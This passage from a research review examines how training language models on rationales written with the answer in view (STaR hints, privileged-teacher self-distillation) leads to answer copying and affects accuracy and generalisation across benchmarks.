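| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.8 | 95.2 | 95.2 | 91.2 | 4.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 27.6 | 79.6 | 92.2 | 90.7 | 1.5 |

These figures are the most relevant to anyone using STaR today, and they are much smaller than the headline penalty. On the 500 test problems, a loss of 4.0 points is 20 problems, and a loss of 1.5 points is seven or eight. The 1.5-point loss is an average over two runs, both of which showed a loss.

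The losses are also smaller than they would be if damage grew in proportion to the share of hinted rationales. In that case, Qwen3-8B would lose 45.8% of 16.2 points, or 7.4, and the DeepSeek model would lose 27.6% of 7.3, or 2.0. Lee and colleagues suggest that the hinted problems also teach the model something new, which is why STaR includes them. If so, this benefit offset only part of the harm.

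The DeepSeek row shows how a developer could overlook the loss. Training with the hinted rationales included raised the model's score by 11 points, so it looks like a success. The developer would see the loss only by comparing this run with one that left those rationales out.

A drop in accuracy of this size may not be specific to copying, because other text that a model would not have written unaided can also be poor training material. Lee and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B on the reference solutions in their full training corpus, and its MATH-500 accuracy fell to 90.8%, slightly below the version with hints. Phan and colleagues saw a similar pattern on GSM8K, where their PaLM 2 model scored 58.6% after training on human-written solutions and 77.9% after training on its own correct samples.

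### Why hints helped STaR

In STaR, by contrast, hints raised accuracy on CommonsenseQA and greatly sped up learning in arithmetic. Zelikman and colleagues left open when and why rationalization helps. Their setup differed from Lee and colleagues' in at least four ways that could explain the opposite result: a weaker model, shorter rationales, multiple-choice questions and many rounds of training. No experiment has varied any of these while comparing hinted with unhinted rationales, but indirect evidence exists on the first three.

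GPT-J was a weaker starting model than Qwen3-8B. It failed most CommonsenseQA questions before training, so it had a lot of room to improve. Qwen3-8B already scored 95.2% on MATH-500 and gained nothing from self-training, even without hints. An experiment on a model that already scores this high can measure damage but is unlikely to show a benefit.

The DeepSeek model appears to have had more room to improve, and it still scored 1.5 points lower with hints. But its untrained score on MATH-500 is in doubt, because Lee and colleagues measured 79.6% and Kim and colleagues measured 92.2%. Much of the apparent gain from self-training may therefore have come from adapting to the test conditions, for instance by finishing more solutions within the limit.

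The best evidence that hints can help a weaker model comes from Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ExPO*. Their method gives a model the correct answer, asks it to explain how to reach it, and uses the explanation as a positive example in reinforcement learning. They report that this worked better than training on expert-written solutions, especially on the hardest level of the MATH dataset, where the starting model struggles most. Their experiments included Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which is weaker than Qwen3-8B and also writes much shorter solutions, so the result doesn't show whether model strength or solution length matters. The comparison with expert solutions also doesn't test whether these explanations work better than rationales the model writes without seeing the answer.

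Zhou and colleagues argue that the model should be fairly likely to write a good training example unaided, and that the example should make the correct answer more likely. In the earlier notation, $p(r\mid x)$ and $p(y\mid x,r)$, the two factors of the posterior over rationales, should both be high.

The argument for the first property starts from the expected number of correct answers, $J$. A small training step on a correct attempt $(r,a)$ changes $J$ by an amount proportional to

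$$p_M(r,a\mid x)\,\lVert\nabla\log p_M(r,a\mid x)\rVert^2$$

plus a sum of terms for all other attempts and questions. Zhou and colleagues argue that this sum is usually small because the gradients of unrelated texts point in nearly unrelated directions. A text that the model would almost never write then contributes little, which would explain why its own hinted explanations can beat an expert's.

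However, the neglected terms include the effect on every other question, which is where both generalisation and the harm from copying would appear. The second property doesn't exclude copying either. "The answer is grocery cart" makes the correct answer almost certain, so it meets that test better than many arguments that don't copy the answer.

STaR rationales are short, so a model that commits to an answer in the first sentence skips little reasoning. A long chain of thought gives the model room to explore and correct itself, and committing early can prevent it from doing either.

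*What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* (2026) offers indirect support from a related method, in which a copy of the model that sees the answer or solution guides the training. Training Qwen3-1.7B on short, direct responses improved its accuracy, while training it on long reasoning with the same guidance lowered its accuracy below the untrained model's. This happened whether the guiding copy saw only the answer, a clean solution or a full reasoning trace. The switch to long reasoning also changed how much of each response the training covered, so length may not be the only cause.

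Lee and colleagues found no clear penalty on two multiple-choice tests of knowledge and science. Their models had trained on mathematics, though, so the result doesn't show that training on hinted rationales for multiple-choice questions is safe.

Answer format can't be the whole explanation, since STaR's arithmetic task wasn't multiple choice and benefited most from hints. Zelikman and colleagues note that a wrong scratchpad very often led to a wrong answer, though less reliably when the model had a hint. The answer filter therefore still checked the steps to some extent. When they later added longer sums to the training, the model also solved many 9- and 10-digit sums, which were not in its training data. Hints seem to have worked best where the fixed format of the steps made it hard to reach the answer without working through them.

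Researchers disagree about whether to show a model the correct answer as a hint. *Beyond Human Data* (2023), which describes a self-training method close to STaR, reports that in preliminary tests hints substantially increased the number of correct answers with incorrect reasoning. According to *AdaSTaR*, most later STaR-based methods draw many samples per problem, and methods that do so omit hints. But *Answer-Conditioned Chain-of-Thought Distillation for Few-Shot Industrial Vision with Small VLMs* (Rao, 2026) recommends showing the answer. A large model sees a factory image with its correct label and explains the label, and a model with 3 billion parameters trains on the explanations. This task needs a short justification for one label, so it is more like CommonsenseQA than a competition problem.

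Lee and colleagues trained for one round, so every hinted rationale stayed in the training set. STaR trains for many rounds, and the share of hinted rationales shrinks as the model improves. Hints could therefore work as temporary support, unless the model carries the habit of announcing answers into the rationales it writes without hints. Running Lee and colleagues' last comparison for several rounds, with a model that still has a lot to learn, would help show which happens.

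## Whether the damage carries over to other tasks

A model trained on maths rationales that copy the answer from a hint might do worse only in mathematics, or it might learn more generally to answer before working anything out. A new task can be harder than the training problems, have longer inputs, come from another subject, or require another answer format, such as multiple choice. Most experiments change several of these at once. Much of the evidence outside mathematics comes from studies of rationale training in general, in which no model was trained on rationales it had written from a hint.

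### Harder problems and other subjects

The damage carries over to harder problems. Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on problems it could solve within two attempts, and the leakage penalty was largest on the olympiad-level AIME problems. Accuracies (in percent) on the five difficulty levels of MATH-500 show the trend in more detail.

| Level | Answer-blind | Answer-conditioned |
| --- | --- | --- |
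| 1 (easiest) | 95.3 | 95.3 |
| 2 | 98.1 | 84.1 |
| 3 | 98.4 | 83.5 |
| 4 | 95.6 | 74.2 |
| 5 | 89.8 | 70.9 |

Answer-conditioned training didn't lower scores at level 1 but lowered them by 14 points at level 2. Many level 1 problems take only a step or two, so a model that states the answer at once skips very little. The number of steps can't fully explain the losses, though. GSM8K problems take two to eight steps, and scores there fell by only about five points, presumably because each step is easy.

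The evidence on other subjects is weaker. Minerva, where the penalty was about ten points, includes university science as well as mathematics, so the damage isn't limited to problems that look like the training set. But its questions still require calculations and a free-form answer. The penalties in programming don't show transfer, because those models had trained on programming rationales. A direct test would be to give programming problems to the models trained on mathematics.

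### No penalty on multiple-choice tests

Lee and colleagues also tested the maths-trained models on two multiple-choice benchmarks. GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions. They used 2,000 questions from MMLU, which covers dozens of school, university and professional subjects. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over three training runs for the trained models.

| Test | Untrained | Answer-blind | Answer-conditioned |
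| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPQA-Diamond | 41.9 | 37.6 | 40.2 |
| MMLU | 54.9 | 54.8 | 54.0 |

The answer-conditioned models scored 2.6 points higher on GPQA-Diamond and 0.8 points lower on MMLU, but neither difference is distinguishable from zero. Lee and colleagues conclude that the harm is limited to tasks where the model has to derive the answer, since it can pick a multiple-choice option without doing so.

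The result at level 1 of MATH-500 fits this explanation, and so does the result on MMLU, where many questions mostly test whether the model knows a fact. The explanation is less convincing for GPQA-Diamond, where many physics and chemistry questions take several steps of calculation even with four options to choose from.

The tests may also have been too insensitive to show a loss. Suppose a model solves a share $k$ of the questions and guesses at random among four options on the rest. Its expected score is

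$$k+\tfrac14(1-k)$$

By this formula, the answer-blind models solved about 17% of GPQA-Diamond and 40% of MMLU. On MATH-500, answer-conditioned training reduced the model's number of correct answers by 17%. If the training also left the model guessing on 17% of the questions it could otherwise solve on these two benchmarks, its score would fall by $0.75\times0.17\times k$, or 2.1 points on GPQA-Diamond and 5.1 points on MMLU.

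A loss of 2.1 points on GPQA-Diamond is about four questions. The standard error of a single run on 198 questions is about 3.4 points, so a loss of that size could easily go undetected, and the result is weak evidence either way. The standard error on MMLU is only about 1.1 points, so a loss of five points would probably have shown up. The MMLU result is therefore decent evidence that the damage was smaller there than in mathematics.

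The untrained model's scores are also a reason for caution. It solves 95.2% of MATH-500 but gets only 54.9% on MMLU and 41.9% on GPQA-Diamond in this set-up. The prompts, the token limit or the program that read the answers may have kept it from using its reasoning. If so, the tests were less able to detect damage than they should have been. For example, if the answer-blind model had solved half of GPQA-Diamond, the same proportional loss would have been 6.4 points, which is much easier to detect.

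Even if the null result is real, it doesn't show why the models are unharmed. The multiple-choice tests differ from MATH-500 in subject, in answer format, and in how much a model can answer from memory. Cheng and colleagues found that weaker models often gave the right answer on MMLU-Pro before the rationale they were reading had stated it, so answering early may do little harm on such questions. Lee and colleagues could separate these explanations by adding four options to the MATH-500 problems or removing the options from GPQA-Diamond. If the damage on MATH-500 disappeared once the problems had options, the format would be responsible.

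### Longer inputs

GPT-J solved many 9- and 10-digit sums, which is the main evidence that training with hints can generalise to longer inputs than any in the training data. Zelikman and colleagues first trained the model on sums of one to five digits. Shortly before the 20th round they added longer sums, still using hints and keeping the number of training examples per round the same. The longer sums seemed to make training less stable, for reasons they couldn't identify.

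The same experiment wasn't run without hints, so the results don't show that hints helped with longer sums. But they do show that a model can train on hinted rationales and still generalise to longer sums than it has seen.

The format of the scratchpad probably explains why. To add 58 and 67, the model adds 8 and 7, writes 5 and carries 1, then adds 5, 6 and the carried 1 to reach 125. If the prompt already contains 125, the model could copy the 5 instead of adding 8 and 7, but it would write the same line, and it would still have to write the carry, which the hint doesn't contain. A scratchpad partly copied from the hint can therefore still be a good example of addition. In a long solution to a competition problem, the model has much more freedom in what it writes, and copying changes the solution.

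Generalising to longer problems is difficult even when nothing was copied from a hint. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers of roughly 10 million parameters to evaluate nested expressions such as `add(square(2), 1)`, keeping only the last digit of any number. They used supervised training rather than self-training, and a program generated the traces, so every step was correct.

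One experiment compared two ways of learning from the same traces. A standard chain-of-thought model saw the complete trace at every step. A "recursive model" opened a fresh context for each subproblem and passed back only the answer, so it never saw the steps of other subproblems.

In one experiment, a chain-of-thought model and a recursive model were trained on traces of at most 595 tokens. Both were 99.6% accurate on new problems in the upper half of that range. The chain-of-thought model's accuracy fell to 79.0% on traces up to a quarter longer than the limit, and to 14.2% on traces one and a half to two times the limit. The recursive model stayed above 99% in both ranges. A sharp drop on longer problems is therefore weak evidence that a model learned from copied answers, because training on entirely correct traces can also cause one.

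### A planted answer to copy

Yang and colleagues also tested copying directly, by building problems in which an earlier value in the trace happened to equal the final answer. The problems had the form

$$\big(z^4+Y\big)\bmod 10$$

where $z$ is the value of a nested expression that the model has to evaluate first. In training, they always chose $Y=(z-z^4)\bmod 10$, which makes the final answer equal to $z$.

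For example, if the nested expression gives $z=3$, then $z^4=81$, which ends in 1. In training, $Y$ is 2, so the answer is 3. A model can get this right by adding 1 and 2, or by copying the 3 from earlier in the trace. For the test, Yang and colleagues drew a new $Y$. If $Y=5$, the correct answer is 6, but a model that copies still answers 3.

The table gives the results of this experiment and two others with different shortcuts. Each figure is a percentage of 300 expressions. The "shortcut rate" is the share of the chain-of-thought model's answers that matched the shortcut once it no longer worked.

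| Shortcut available in training | Chain of thought, training conditions | Chain of thought, link broken | Shortcut rate | Recursive model, link broken |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copy an earlier returned value | 100.0 | 7.0 | 92.7 | 87.3 |
| Copy a number from a hidden intermediate step | 99.7 | 0.3 | 99.3 | 86.0 |
| Use the answer's odd or even position in the trace | 100.0 | 9.7 | 90.3 | 99.7 |

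In the first experiment, the chain-of-thought model fell from a perfect score to 7.0%, and 92.7% of its answers were the copied value. It usually evaluated the nested expression correctly and then returned the result as its final answer. In the third experiment, which used true-or-false questions, the model scored 9.7%. This is far below the 50% expected from random guessing, which shows that the model had learned the wrong rule. In three other experiments with sums of intermediate values or positions, the chain-of-thought model scored at most 14.7% once the shortcut stopped working.

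This is strong evidence that a model can learn to copy from traces in which every step is correct. It also shows why a test on similar problems may not reveal the copying. Yang and colleagues explain this with a standard result from learning theory. Suppose a rule $f$ fits all $n$ training examples, drawn independently from some distribution, and takes $|f|$ bits to write down in a fixed code. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every such rule has an error rate on new examples from the same distribution of at most

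$$\frac{|f|\ln 2+\ln(1/\delta)}{n}$$

For a 100-bit rule, 10,000 examples and $\delta=0.05$, the limit is about 0.7%. It applies whether the rule copies the answer or calculates it. If the copying rule is shorter, its limit is lower, and a learner that prefers short rules will choose it. But the limit holds only for problems where copying still works. Neural networks don't literally search for the shortest rule, so the measured shortcut rates are better evidence than the theorem.

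The comparison with STaR is imperfect. Yang and colleagues' model still had a value to copy during the test, although it was the wrong one. STaR removes the hint before training, so on a new question the model has nothing to copy and can only guess early or work through the problem. A closer parallel is the experiment in which Zelikman and colleagues left hints in some training questions. Those hints always matched the final answer, and the model seemed to learn to follow them.

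The shortcut in these experiments also worked in every training example. In a STaR training set, only some rationales use a hint, and the model has to answer the rest another way. Yang and colleagues didn't test how the shortcut rate changes when the shortcut works only some of the time, which would be more relevant to self-training.

### Language models trained on rationales that leak the answer

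Human-written rationales can leak answers too. In *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales*, Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) studied CoS-E and ECQA, two collections of such rationales for CommonsenseQA. Annotators examined the rationales for 120 questions and judged that 43% of the CoS-E rationales and 83% of the ECQA rationales gave the answer away.

They then trained T5, a language model from Google, to answer questions with the rationale included in the input. For comparison, they did the same with QuaRTz, a set of two-option questions such as whether a box of feathers is lighter or heavier than a box of bricks. Each question comes with a general statement that helps with the answer but doesn't reveal it. The table shows accuracy in percent.

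| Rationales | Trained without them, tested without | Trained with them, tested with | Trained with them, tested without |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CoS-E | 57.0 | 78.5 | 48.2 |
| ECQA, sentences in random order | 57.0 | 96.6 | 38.1 |
| QuaRTz statements | 70.9 | 81.5 | 64.7 |

The models did very well when the input included rationales, but when the rationales were removed, they did worse than models trained without any. The ECQA model lost 19 points, apparently because it had learned to read the answer off the rationale.

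However, the QuaRTz model also lost six points, although its statements leaked nothing. A model that has always had extra text in its input may do badly without it. Random guessing would score 20% on CommonsenseQA and 50% on QuaRTz, so it is fairer to measure each loss as a share of the model's advantage over guessing. By that measure, the ECQA model lost 51%, the CoS-E model 24% and the QuaRTz model 30%. The CoS-E model lost a smaller share than the QuaRTz model even though many of its rationales leaked the answer. Leakage may explain part of the ECQA loss, but it can't explain the overall pattern.

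Sun and colleagues found clearer evidence that a model can use sentence order as a shortcut. ECQA rationales explain the correct option before discussing the wrong ones. A model trained with 30% of the rationales in their original order scored 97.5% on rationales in that order and 66.9% when the sentences were shuffled. A model trained on shuffled rationales scored about 96% on both. The first model had learned to use the position of the answer, much like Yang and colleagues' model in the odd-or-even experiment.

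All of these models received the rationale as input, whereas a model trained with STaR has to write its own. The results therefore show what models learn to do with a leaked answer, but not whether this habit affects rationales they write themselves.

### Explaining the answer after giving it

A rationale that comes after the answer can't help the model find it, but training on such rationales could still change what the model learns. Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022), in *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested this with human-written explanations and six models of 140 to 774 million parameters. One task was to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The training data for this task contain accidental patterns, called spurious correlations. For example, sentence pairs with the word "sleeping" are unusually often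 contradictions, so a model can score well by reacting to the word without comparing the sentences. To measure how much the models relied on such patterns, the researchers tested them on questions where the patterns give the wrong answer.

Learning to explain answers made several models rely less on these patterns when there was little training data, but often made them rely on the patterns more when there was more. Within a model family, larger models tended to benefit more than smaller ones. Results on commonsense questions were mixed, with some harm to most models at the largest data size.

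These experiments involve no hints, but the text puts the answer first, like a copied rationale that opens with its conclusion. The mixed results suggest that stating the answer first isn't always harmful on tasks that a model can often do in a single step, which fits the absence of a penalty on MMLU. The results also show that a plausible explanation doesn't guarantee that a model has learned to answer for the right reasons.

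### Answer-conditioned rationales and unseen language tasks

In *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding*, Shi, Bian and colleagues (2025) give the most direct evidence that training with answer-conditioned rationales can help on unfamiliar tasks. They collected 34 Chinese datasets covering 11 kinds of task, including reading comprehension and deciding whether two questions mean the same thing. Hunyuan-turbo, a large commercial model, wrote about 250,000 rationales with the correct label in its prompt. Annotators rated a sample of rationales more highly when the prompt included the label.

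To test generalisation, Shi and colleagues trained Qwen1.5 models on all the tasks except the one they tested. They report that adding rationales to the training data improved accuracy on the unseen tasks, and that the trained models rivalled models ten times larger. So training on answer-conditioned rationales doesn't always make a model worse at new tasks.

However, the comparison was with training on labels alone. No model was trained on rationales written without the label, so the study can't show whether hiding the label would have worked even better. It did for the DeepSeek model in Lee and colleagues' STaR experiment, which improved after training with hinted rationales but improved more without them.

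How the rationales were used in training also made a large difference. The table shows average accuracy in percent across five tasks, with each model tested on the task it was trained on.

| Training method | Answer given | Qwen1.5, 0.5 billion parameters | Qwen1.5, 7 billion parameters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Labels only | directly | 73.4 | 88.5 |
| Rationale followed by label | after a rationale | 61.3 | 80.0 |

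Both models did worse when they wrote a rationale before the label, as in STaR, than when they gave the label directly. Shi and colleagues suggest that small models over-analyse the text and make mistakes. They also suggest that long rationales reduce the label's influence on training, because the loss is averaged over all tokens. If a 99-token rationale comes before a one-token label, the label accounts for only 1% of the terms in the average.

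Their best method trains the model to produce the label and the rationale as separate outputs for the same input, with an average loss for each. The smaller model then scored 77.0% when it answered directly, better than when it was trained on labels alone. This method lets the model learn from rationales without writing one before it answers. If it has learned to state the answer early in its rationales, that is unlikely to affect the label.

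### When wrong or irrelevant reasoning does no harm

Zelikman and colleagues conclude from STaR's runs at higher temperatures that training on bad or irrelevant reasoning prevents generalisation. If that were true in general, models trained on copied rationales should also do badly on new tasks. But some later experiments found that flawed reasoning can be useful for training.

*Hint Tuning* (2026) found reasoning traces useful even when they ended in wrong answers, and Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) improved a mathematics model by training it on all its own responses, right or wrong. Lee and colleagues' shortened answer-blind rationales also did no harm, although shortening them often removed part of the reasoning.

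In Sun and colleagues' results, a model trained with rationales outscored one trained without them even on questions whose rationales had no useful content. About 44% of the CoS-E rationales, such as "This word is most relevant", neither leak the answer nor add any knowledge. On questions with these rationales, the first model scored 58.0% and the second 46.0%. Most of this 12-point gain probably came from learning to ignore useless text. The unfamiliar text seems to have lowered the second model's score, which was 57.0% on the full set of questions when the input contained no rationale.

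Ross and colleagues ran a more direct test by pairing each training example with another example's rationale. The table shows results for BART-large, one of the models they tested, trained on 1,000 examples. Three other models followed a similar trend. The first column of figures gives accuracy in percent without rationales, and the others give the change in percentage points.

| Test | No rationales | Correct rationales | Mismatched rationales |
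| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary test questions | 84.6 | +1.1 | −0.6 |
| Questions edited by people to change the label | 71.2 | +1.8 | −2.1 |
| Questions on which accidental patterns mislead | 73.8 | +2.0 | −2.5 |
| HANS, a test of reliance on superficial word patterns | 50.2 | +0.4 | +0.9 |

Mismatched rationales did worse than correct ones everywhere except on HANS. HANS has two labels and the model scored about 50%, about what guessing would give, so the small gain there means little. The differences are modest, and the drop on the misleading questions has a standard error of 1.6 points. Still, the differences suggest that the content of a rationale matters even when the rationale comes after the answer.

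In another experiment, explanations of why the correct option is right raised BART-large's accuracy on commonsense questions from 48.3% to 50.5%, while explanations of why the other options are wrong lowered it to 44.2%. Cutting the wrong-option explanations to the same maximum length as the others didn't help. Both kinds are relevant to the question, so relevance alone doesn't make an explanation good training material.

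Copied reasoning may be harmful despite the evidence that flawed reasoning can help, because its flaws are different. When a model fails a problem without seeing the answer, its attempt still consists of steps it can use on a new problem, such as trying a method or checking a result. A rationale built around a hint may contain no mistakes, but if it opens with the answer, it shows the model doing something it can't do without the hint.

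Lee and colleagues found that rationales were much better training material when the first appearance of the answer was cut out, leaving a gap, than when they were left intact. A further test would replace the early answer with a wrong number and keep the correct final answer. If accuracy fell as much as it did with the correct number, the harm would come from learning to state any answer early, and we should expect it on any task where a model has to work before it can answer.

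## Copying when the answer comes through a teacher, a reward or memory

In the methods covered so far, the prompt for the model that writes the rationale includes the answer as a hint. In other training methods, the prompt contains only the question, and the answer influences the model through a teacher, a reward or memory.

| Route | What the model sees while writing | What training rewards | Where copying can enter |
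| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Teacher | Only the question | Matching the token probabilities of a copy that sees the solution | Targets that make sense only with the solution in view |
| Reward | Only the question | Reasoning that makes the correct answer likely | An early guess |
| Memory | Only the question, but earlier training included the answer | A correct final answer | Recall of the answer |

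### A teacher that has read the solution

On-policy self-distillation gives a model feedback on every token it writes, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning gives one reward for the whole rationale. The feedback comes from a second copy of the model that has privileged information, such as a reference solution. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026), a critical review of the method, describes a training step as follows.

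1. The model being trained, called the student, reads a question $x$ and writes a rationale $r$. The paper that introduced the method limits it to 1,024 tokens.
2. A frozen copy of the original model, called the teacher, receives the question, the reference solution $s$ and the student's rationale. It writes nothing. At each position $n$, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given what the student has written up to that point.
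3. A program compares these probabilities with the student's own:

$$D_n=\sum_v \min\!\left(p_0(v\mid x,s,r_{<n})\,\log\frac{p_0(v\mid x,s,r_{<n})}{p_\theta(v\mid x,r_{<n})},\ \tau\right)$$

4. It averages $D_n$ over the rationale, and training changes the student's weights to reduce the average.

$p_0$ is the teacher's distribution, $p_\theta$ is the student's, and the sum runs over all tokens $v$ in the vocabulary. Without the cap $\tau$, $D_n$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the two distributions are equal, and training changes each token's score in proportion to $p_0-p_\theta$.

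Suppose the student has written "The answer is" in response to the grapes question and gives "grocery cart" a probability of 0.02, while the teacher gives it 0.9. (For simplicity, treat the phrase as one token.) Without the cap, training would push up the phrase's score by 0.88, almost as hard as fine-tuning on a copied answer would. With a typical cap of 0.05, the push disappears because the term for "grocery cart", 0.9 × ln 45 or about 3.4, is replaced with the constant 0.05, which has no gradient.

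Smaller differences between the student and the teacher still affect training. If the student gives "wait" a probability of 0.05 and the teacher gives it 0.01, training lowers the student's probability, as long as the other terms stay below the cap. The cap should therefore largely keep the student from learning to announce answers, but the student can still learn subtler habits from a teacher that already has the solution.

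*Is More Privileged Information Better?* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that models mentioned reference solutions, answer keys or hints after this kind of training, although their prompts contained none.

### What the teacher does with the solution

In *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, Qiu and Agarwal (2026) audited the method with Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. They first let the teacher write its own responses to problems that the same model had failed in all 12 attempts. The teacher was right at most 3% of the time without the solution and between 41% and 64% of the time with it. Giving it a solution to a different problem made almost no difference.

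A stronger language model then compared pairs of responses to problems from the same collection, without being told which response came from a prompt with the solution. It confirmed 105 cases in which only that response was correct. In 35 of these (33.3%), the teacher closely reproduced the supplied solution. The response justified its own steps in only 48 (45.7%).

The rates were very different on OpenThoughts, which supplied the training problems. Only 4 of 40 confirmed improvements (10.0%) closely reproduced the solution, and 35 (87.5%) were self-contained. The teacher could presumably do more of the reasoning itself on those problems. Both sets of figures are rough, since the judge confirmed only 40 of the 150 OpenThoughts improvements that an automatic check found.

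These rates also describe text that the teacher wrote for the audit. In training, the teacher only scores the student's text, so the rates show how the teacher uses a solution, not how much copying reaches the student.

Qiu and Agarwal also gave the teacher partial rationales that contained a mistake. When the teacher continued them, having the solution raised its success rate by 22.5 to 26 points. But when asked whether a partial rationale contained an error, the teacher with the solution flagged only 13% to 25.5% of the faulty ones. It may recover by following the solution without finding the mistake. Such a teacher can steer a student towards the right answer but can't reliably show the student where its reasoning went wrong.

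### Gains without the solution

If the student learns from the solution, hiding the solution from the teacher should reduce the gain. Qiu and Agarwal tested this using Qwen3, which has a thinking mode that writes a long chain of thought before responding. With thinking off, the model responds more briefly and does much worse on hard problems. Qiu and Agarwal trained students with thinking off, using a teacher with thinking on. The table gives average accuracy in percent on five sets of competition problems, with thinking off.

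| Model | Before training | Teacher sees only the problem | Teacher also sees the solution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 8.7 | 9.9 | 8.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 16.1 | 43.9 | 28.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 18.4 | 44.7 | 36.1 |

The two larger models improved greatly when the teacher had the solutions, but they improved more when it had none. Most of the gain seems to come from the teacher's thinking mode, which the student partly learns to imitate. A developer who ran only the version with solutions could easily attribute the gain to them by mistake.

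The effect of the solution is easier to see when the teacher and student both use thinking mode. Without the solution, the teacher would start out identical to the student, and the student would have nothing to learn from it. Any change must therefore come from the solution and the prompt around it. After 100 training steps, the standard method left the three models 1.9 to 3.6 points below their starting accuracy.

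A variant called Purified OPSD left them 0.7 to 1.9 points above it. It discounts the part of the teacher's signal that depends only on the solution, and keeps the targets close to what the original model would write from the problem alone. So showing the teacher solutions can help a little, if the training corrects for what the teacher would write only because it has seen them.

### Bare answers, unrelated solutions and plans

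STaR's hint contains only the answer, whereas these teachers usually see a full solution. Li, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, compared training with a teacher that saw only the answer, a full solution, or an unrelated problem with its solution. The table gives average accuracy in percent for five models on competition problems, with the change from before training in brackets. Each column is a different limit on how much the student could write during training.

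| Teacher's extra information | Up to 256 tokens | Up to 1,024 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full solution | 50.5 (+0.9) | 48.6 (−1.0) |
| Solution to an unrelated problem | 48.9 (−0.7) | 48.5 (−1.0) |
| Correct answer only | 45.9 (−3.7) | 44.6 (−5.0) |

The bare answer did the most harm, even though it changed the teacher's predictions least. Before training, the teacher's most likely next token matched the student's 98.0% of the time when the teacher was given only the answer, compared with 95.0% for the unrelated solution and 93.3% for the full solution. At the longer limit, the full solution was only slightly better than the unrelated one.

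Li and colleagues also gave teachers wrong answers. OLMo-3-7B-Think started at 63.5% and fell to 57.4% when the teacher saw correct whole-number answers, 58.9% when a fixed rule made the answers wrong, and 56.9% when they were wrong at random. Qwen3-1.7B started at 34.0% and rose to 39.9%, 42.2% and 40.8% in the same three conditions. Whether the answer was correct made little difference to either model.

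This is the closest experiment to training on rationales with a wrong early answer. It suggests that the student doesn't learn from the content of the answer. It might learn to behave as though it knew an answer, or the teacher's unusual prompt might disturb its writing in some other way. Both models wrote longer responses after training in all of these conditions, but that doesn't rule out early answers, since Lee and colleagues' models also wrote more after training on answer-conditioned rationales.

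Zhao and colleagues replace the reference solution with a plan. A larger model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, writes the plan from the solution, listing the starting state, the goal, the constraints and a sequence of steps. Each step includes an operation, when it applies, what it changes and the resulting state. The plan leaves out the final answer. Only the teacher is given the plan, and the rest of the training stays the same.

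The table shows average accuracy in percent on three sets of competition problems.

| Model | Untrained | Teacher sees solution | Teacher sees plan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 36.7 | 41.1 | 43.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 61.8 | 61.7 | 64.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.3 | 63.6 | 65.4 |

Plans did better at every size, by about two points. However, Zhao and colleagues picked the best checkpoint for each method and benchmark after seeing the scores, which inflates all the trained models' results. Besides omitting the answer, the plans have a different structure from the solutions and come from a much stronger model. The comparison therefore supports giving the teacher a plan, but it doesn't show that hiding the answer caused the improvement.

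### When self-distillation helps

The paper that introduced the method reported that Qwen3-1.7B's score on AIME 2025 rose from 36.7% to 43.9%. Robert and Qader point out that the 43.9% comes from the best checkpoint and that the model finished at 41.1%. AIME has 30 questions a year, so one question is worth more than three percentage points. Their review also cites losses of up to 17% for models that already use long chains of thought.

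They recommend four checks before crediting a gain to the privileged information: a run with empty or random information, a comparison with equal compute, newer test problems, and a model from outside the Qwen family. The last check matters because even random training signals can raise the scores of Qwen models.

Self-distillation seems to help weaker models more. Li and colleagues compared 50 steps of it with 50 steps of GRPO on the same problems. In mathematics, self-distillation raised Qwen3-1.7B's score from 34.0% to 38.0%, slightly more than GRPO did, and took under 1 GPU-hour of training compared with GRPO's 114. It lowered Qwen3-4B's score by 2.2 points and Qwen3-8B's by 3.3. In programming, however, Qwen3-8B gained 0.6 points and the two smaller models lost about a point each. The method is appealing because it needs so little compute, but the small gains could partly be noise.

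### Whether the teacher suppresses doubt

Kim and colleagues' model used far fewer words of doubt, such as "wait" and "maybe", when its prompt contained a full solution and the chain of thought behind it. Most of these words returned when the prompt contained only the short written solution.

| Extra information in the prompt | Accuracy (%) | Average length in tokens | Words of doubt per response |
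| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 30 | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| Short written solution | 78 | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| Full solution with chain of thought | 98 | 1,873 | 8.8 |

So seeing a complete chain of thought, which it can condense, affects a model's confidence much more than knowing how the solution ends. The ending alone is not enough to make the model write with confidence.

The student also learns to express less doubt. Kim and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with SDPO, a closely related method, using a teacher that saw the full solution. The student used fewer words of doubt, and its accuracy fell by about 40% on AIME 2024 and about 15% on AMC 2023. When the teacher saw the short solution instead, the student's accuracy fell less but was still below the untrained model's. Training with GRPO slightly increased both accuracy and the use of words of doubt.

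Qiu and Agarwal found a matching pattern in the targets. In thinking mode, adding a solution changed the gap between teacher and student about 18 to 32 times as much on words of doubt as on numbers and mathematical symbols, depending on the model. These ratios alone don't show whether the teacher made those words less likely, but Kim and colleagues' counts suggest that it did.

There is therefore good evidence that these teachers suppress doubt, but it is less clear that this explains every loss of accuracy. Kim and colleagues' students wrote shorter responses as they got worse, whereas Li and colleagues' students, with both copies in thinking mode, lost 2.8 points on average while writing 18% more. The two studies used different training objectives, so the same kind of teacher may do harm in more than one way.

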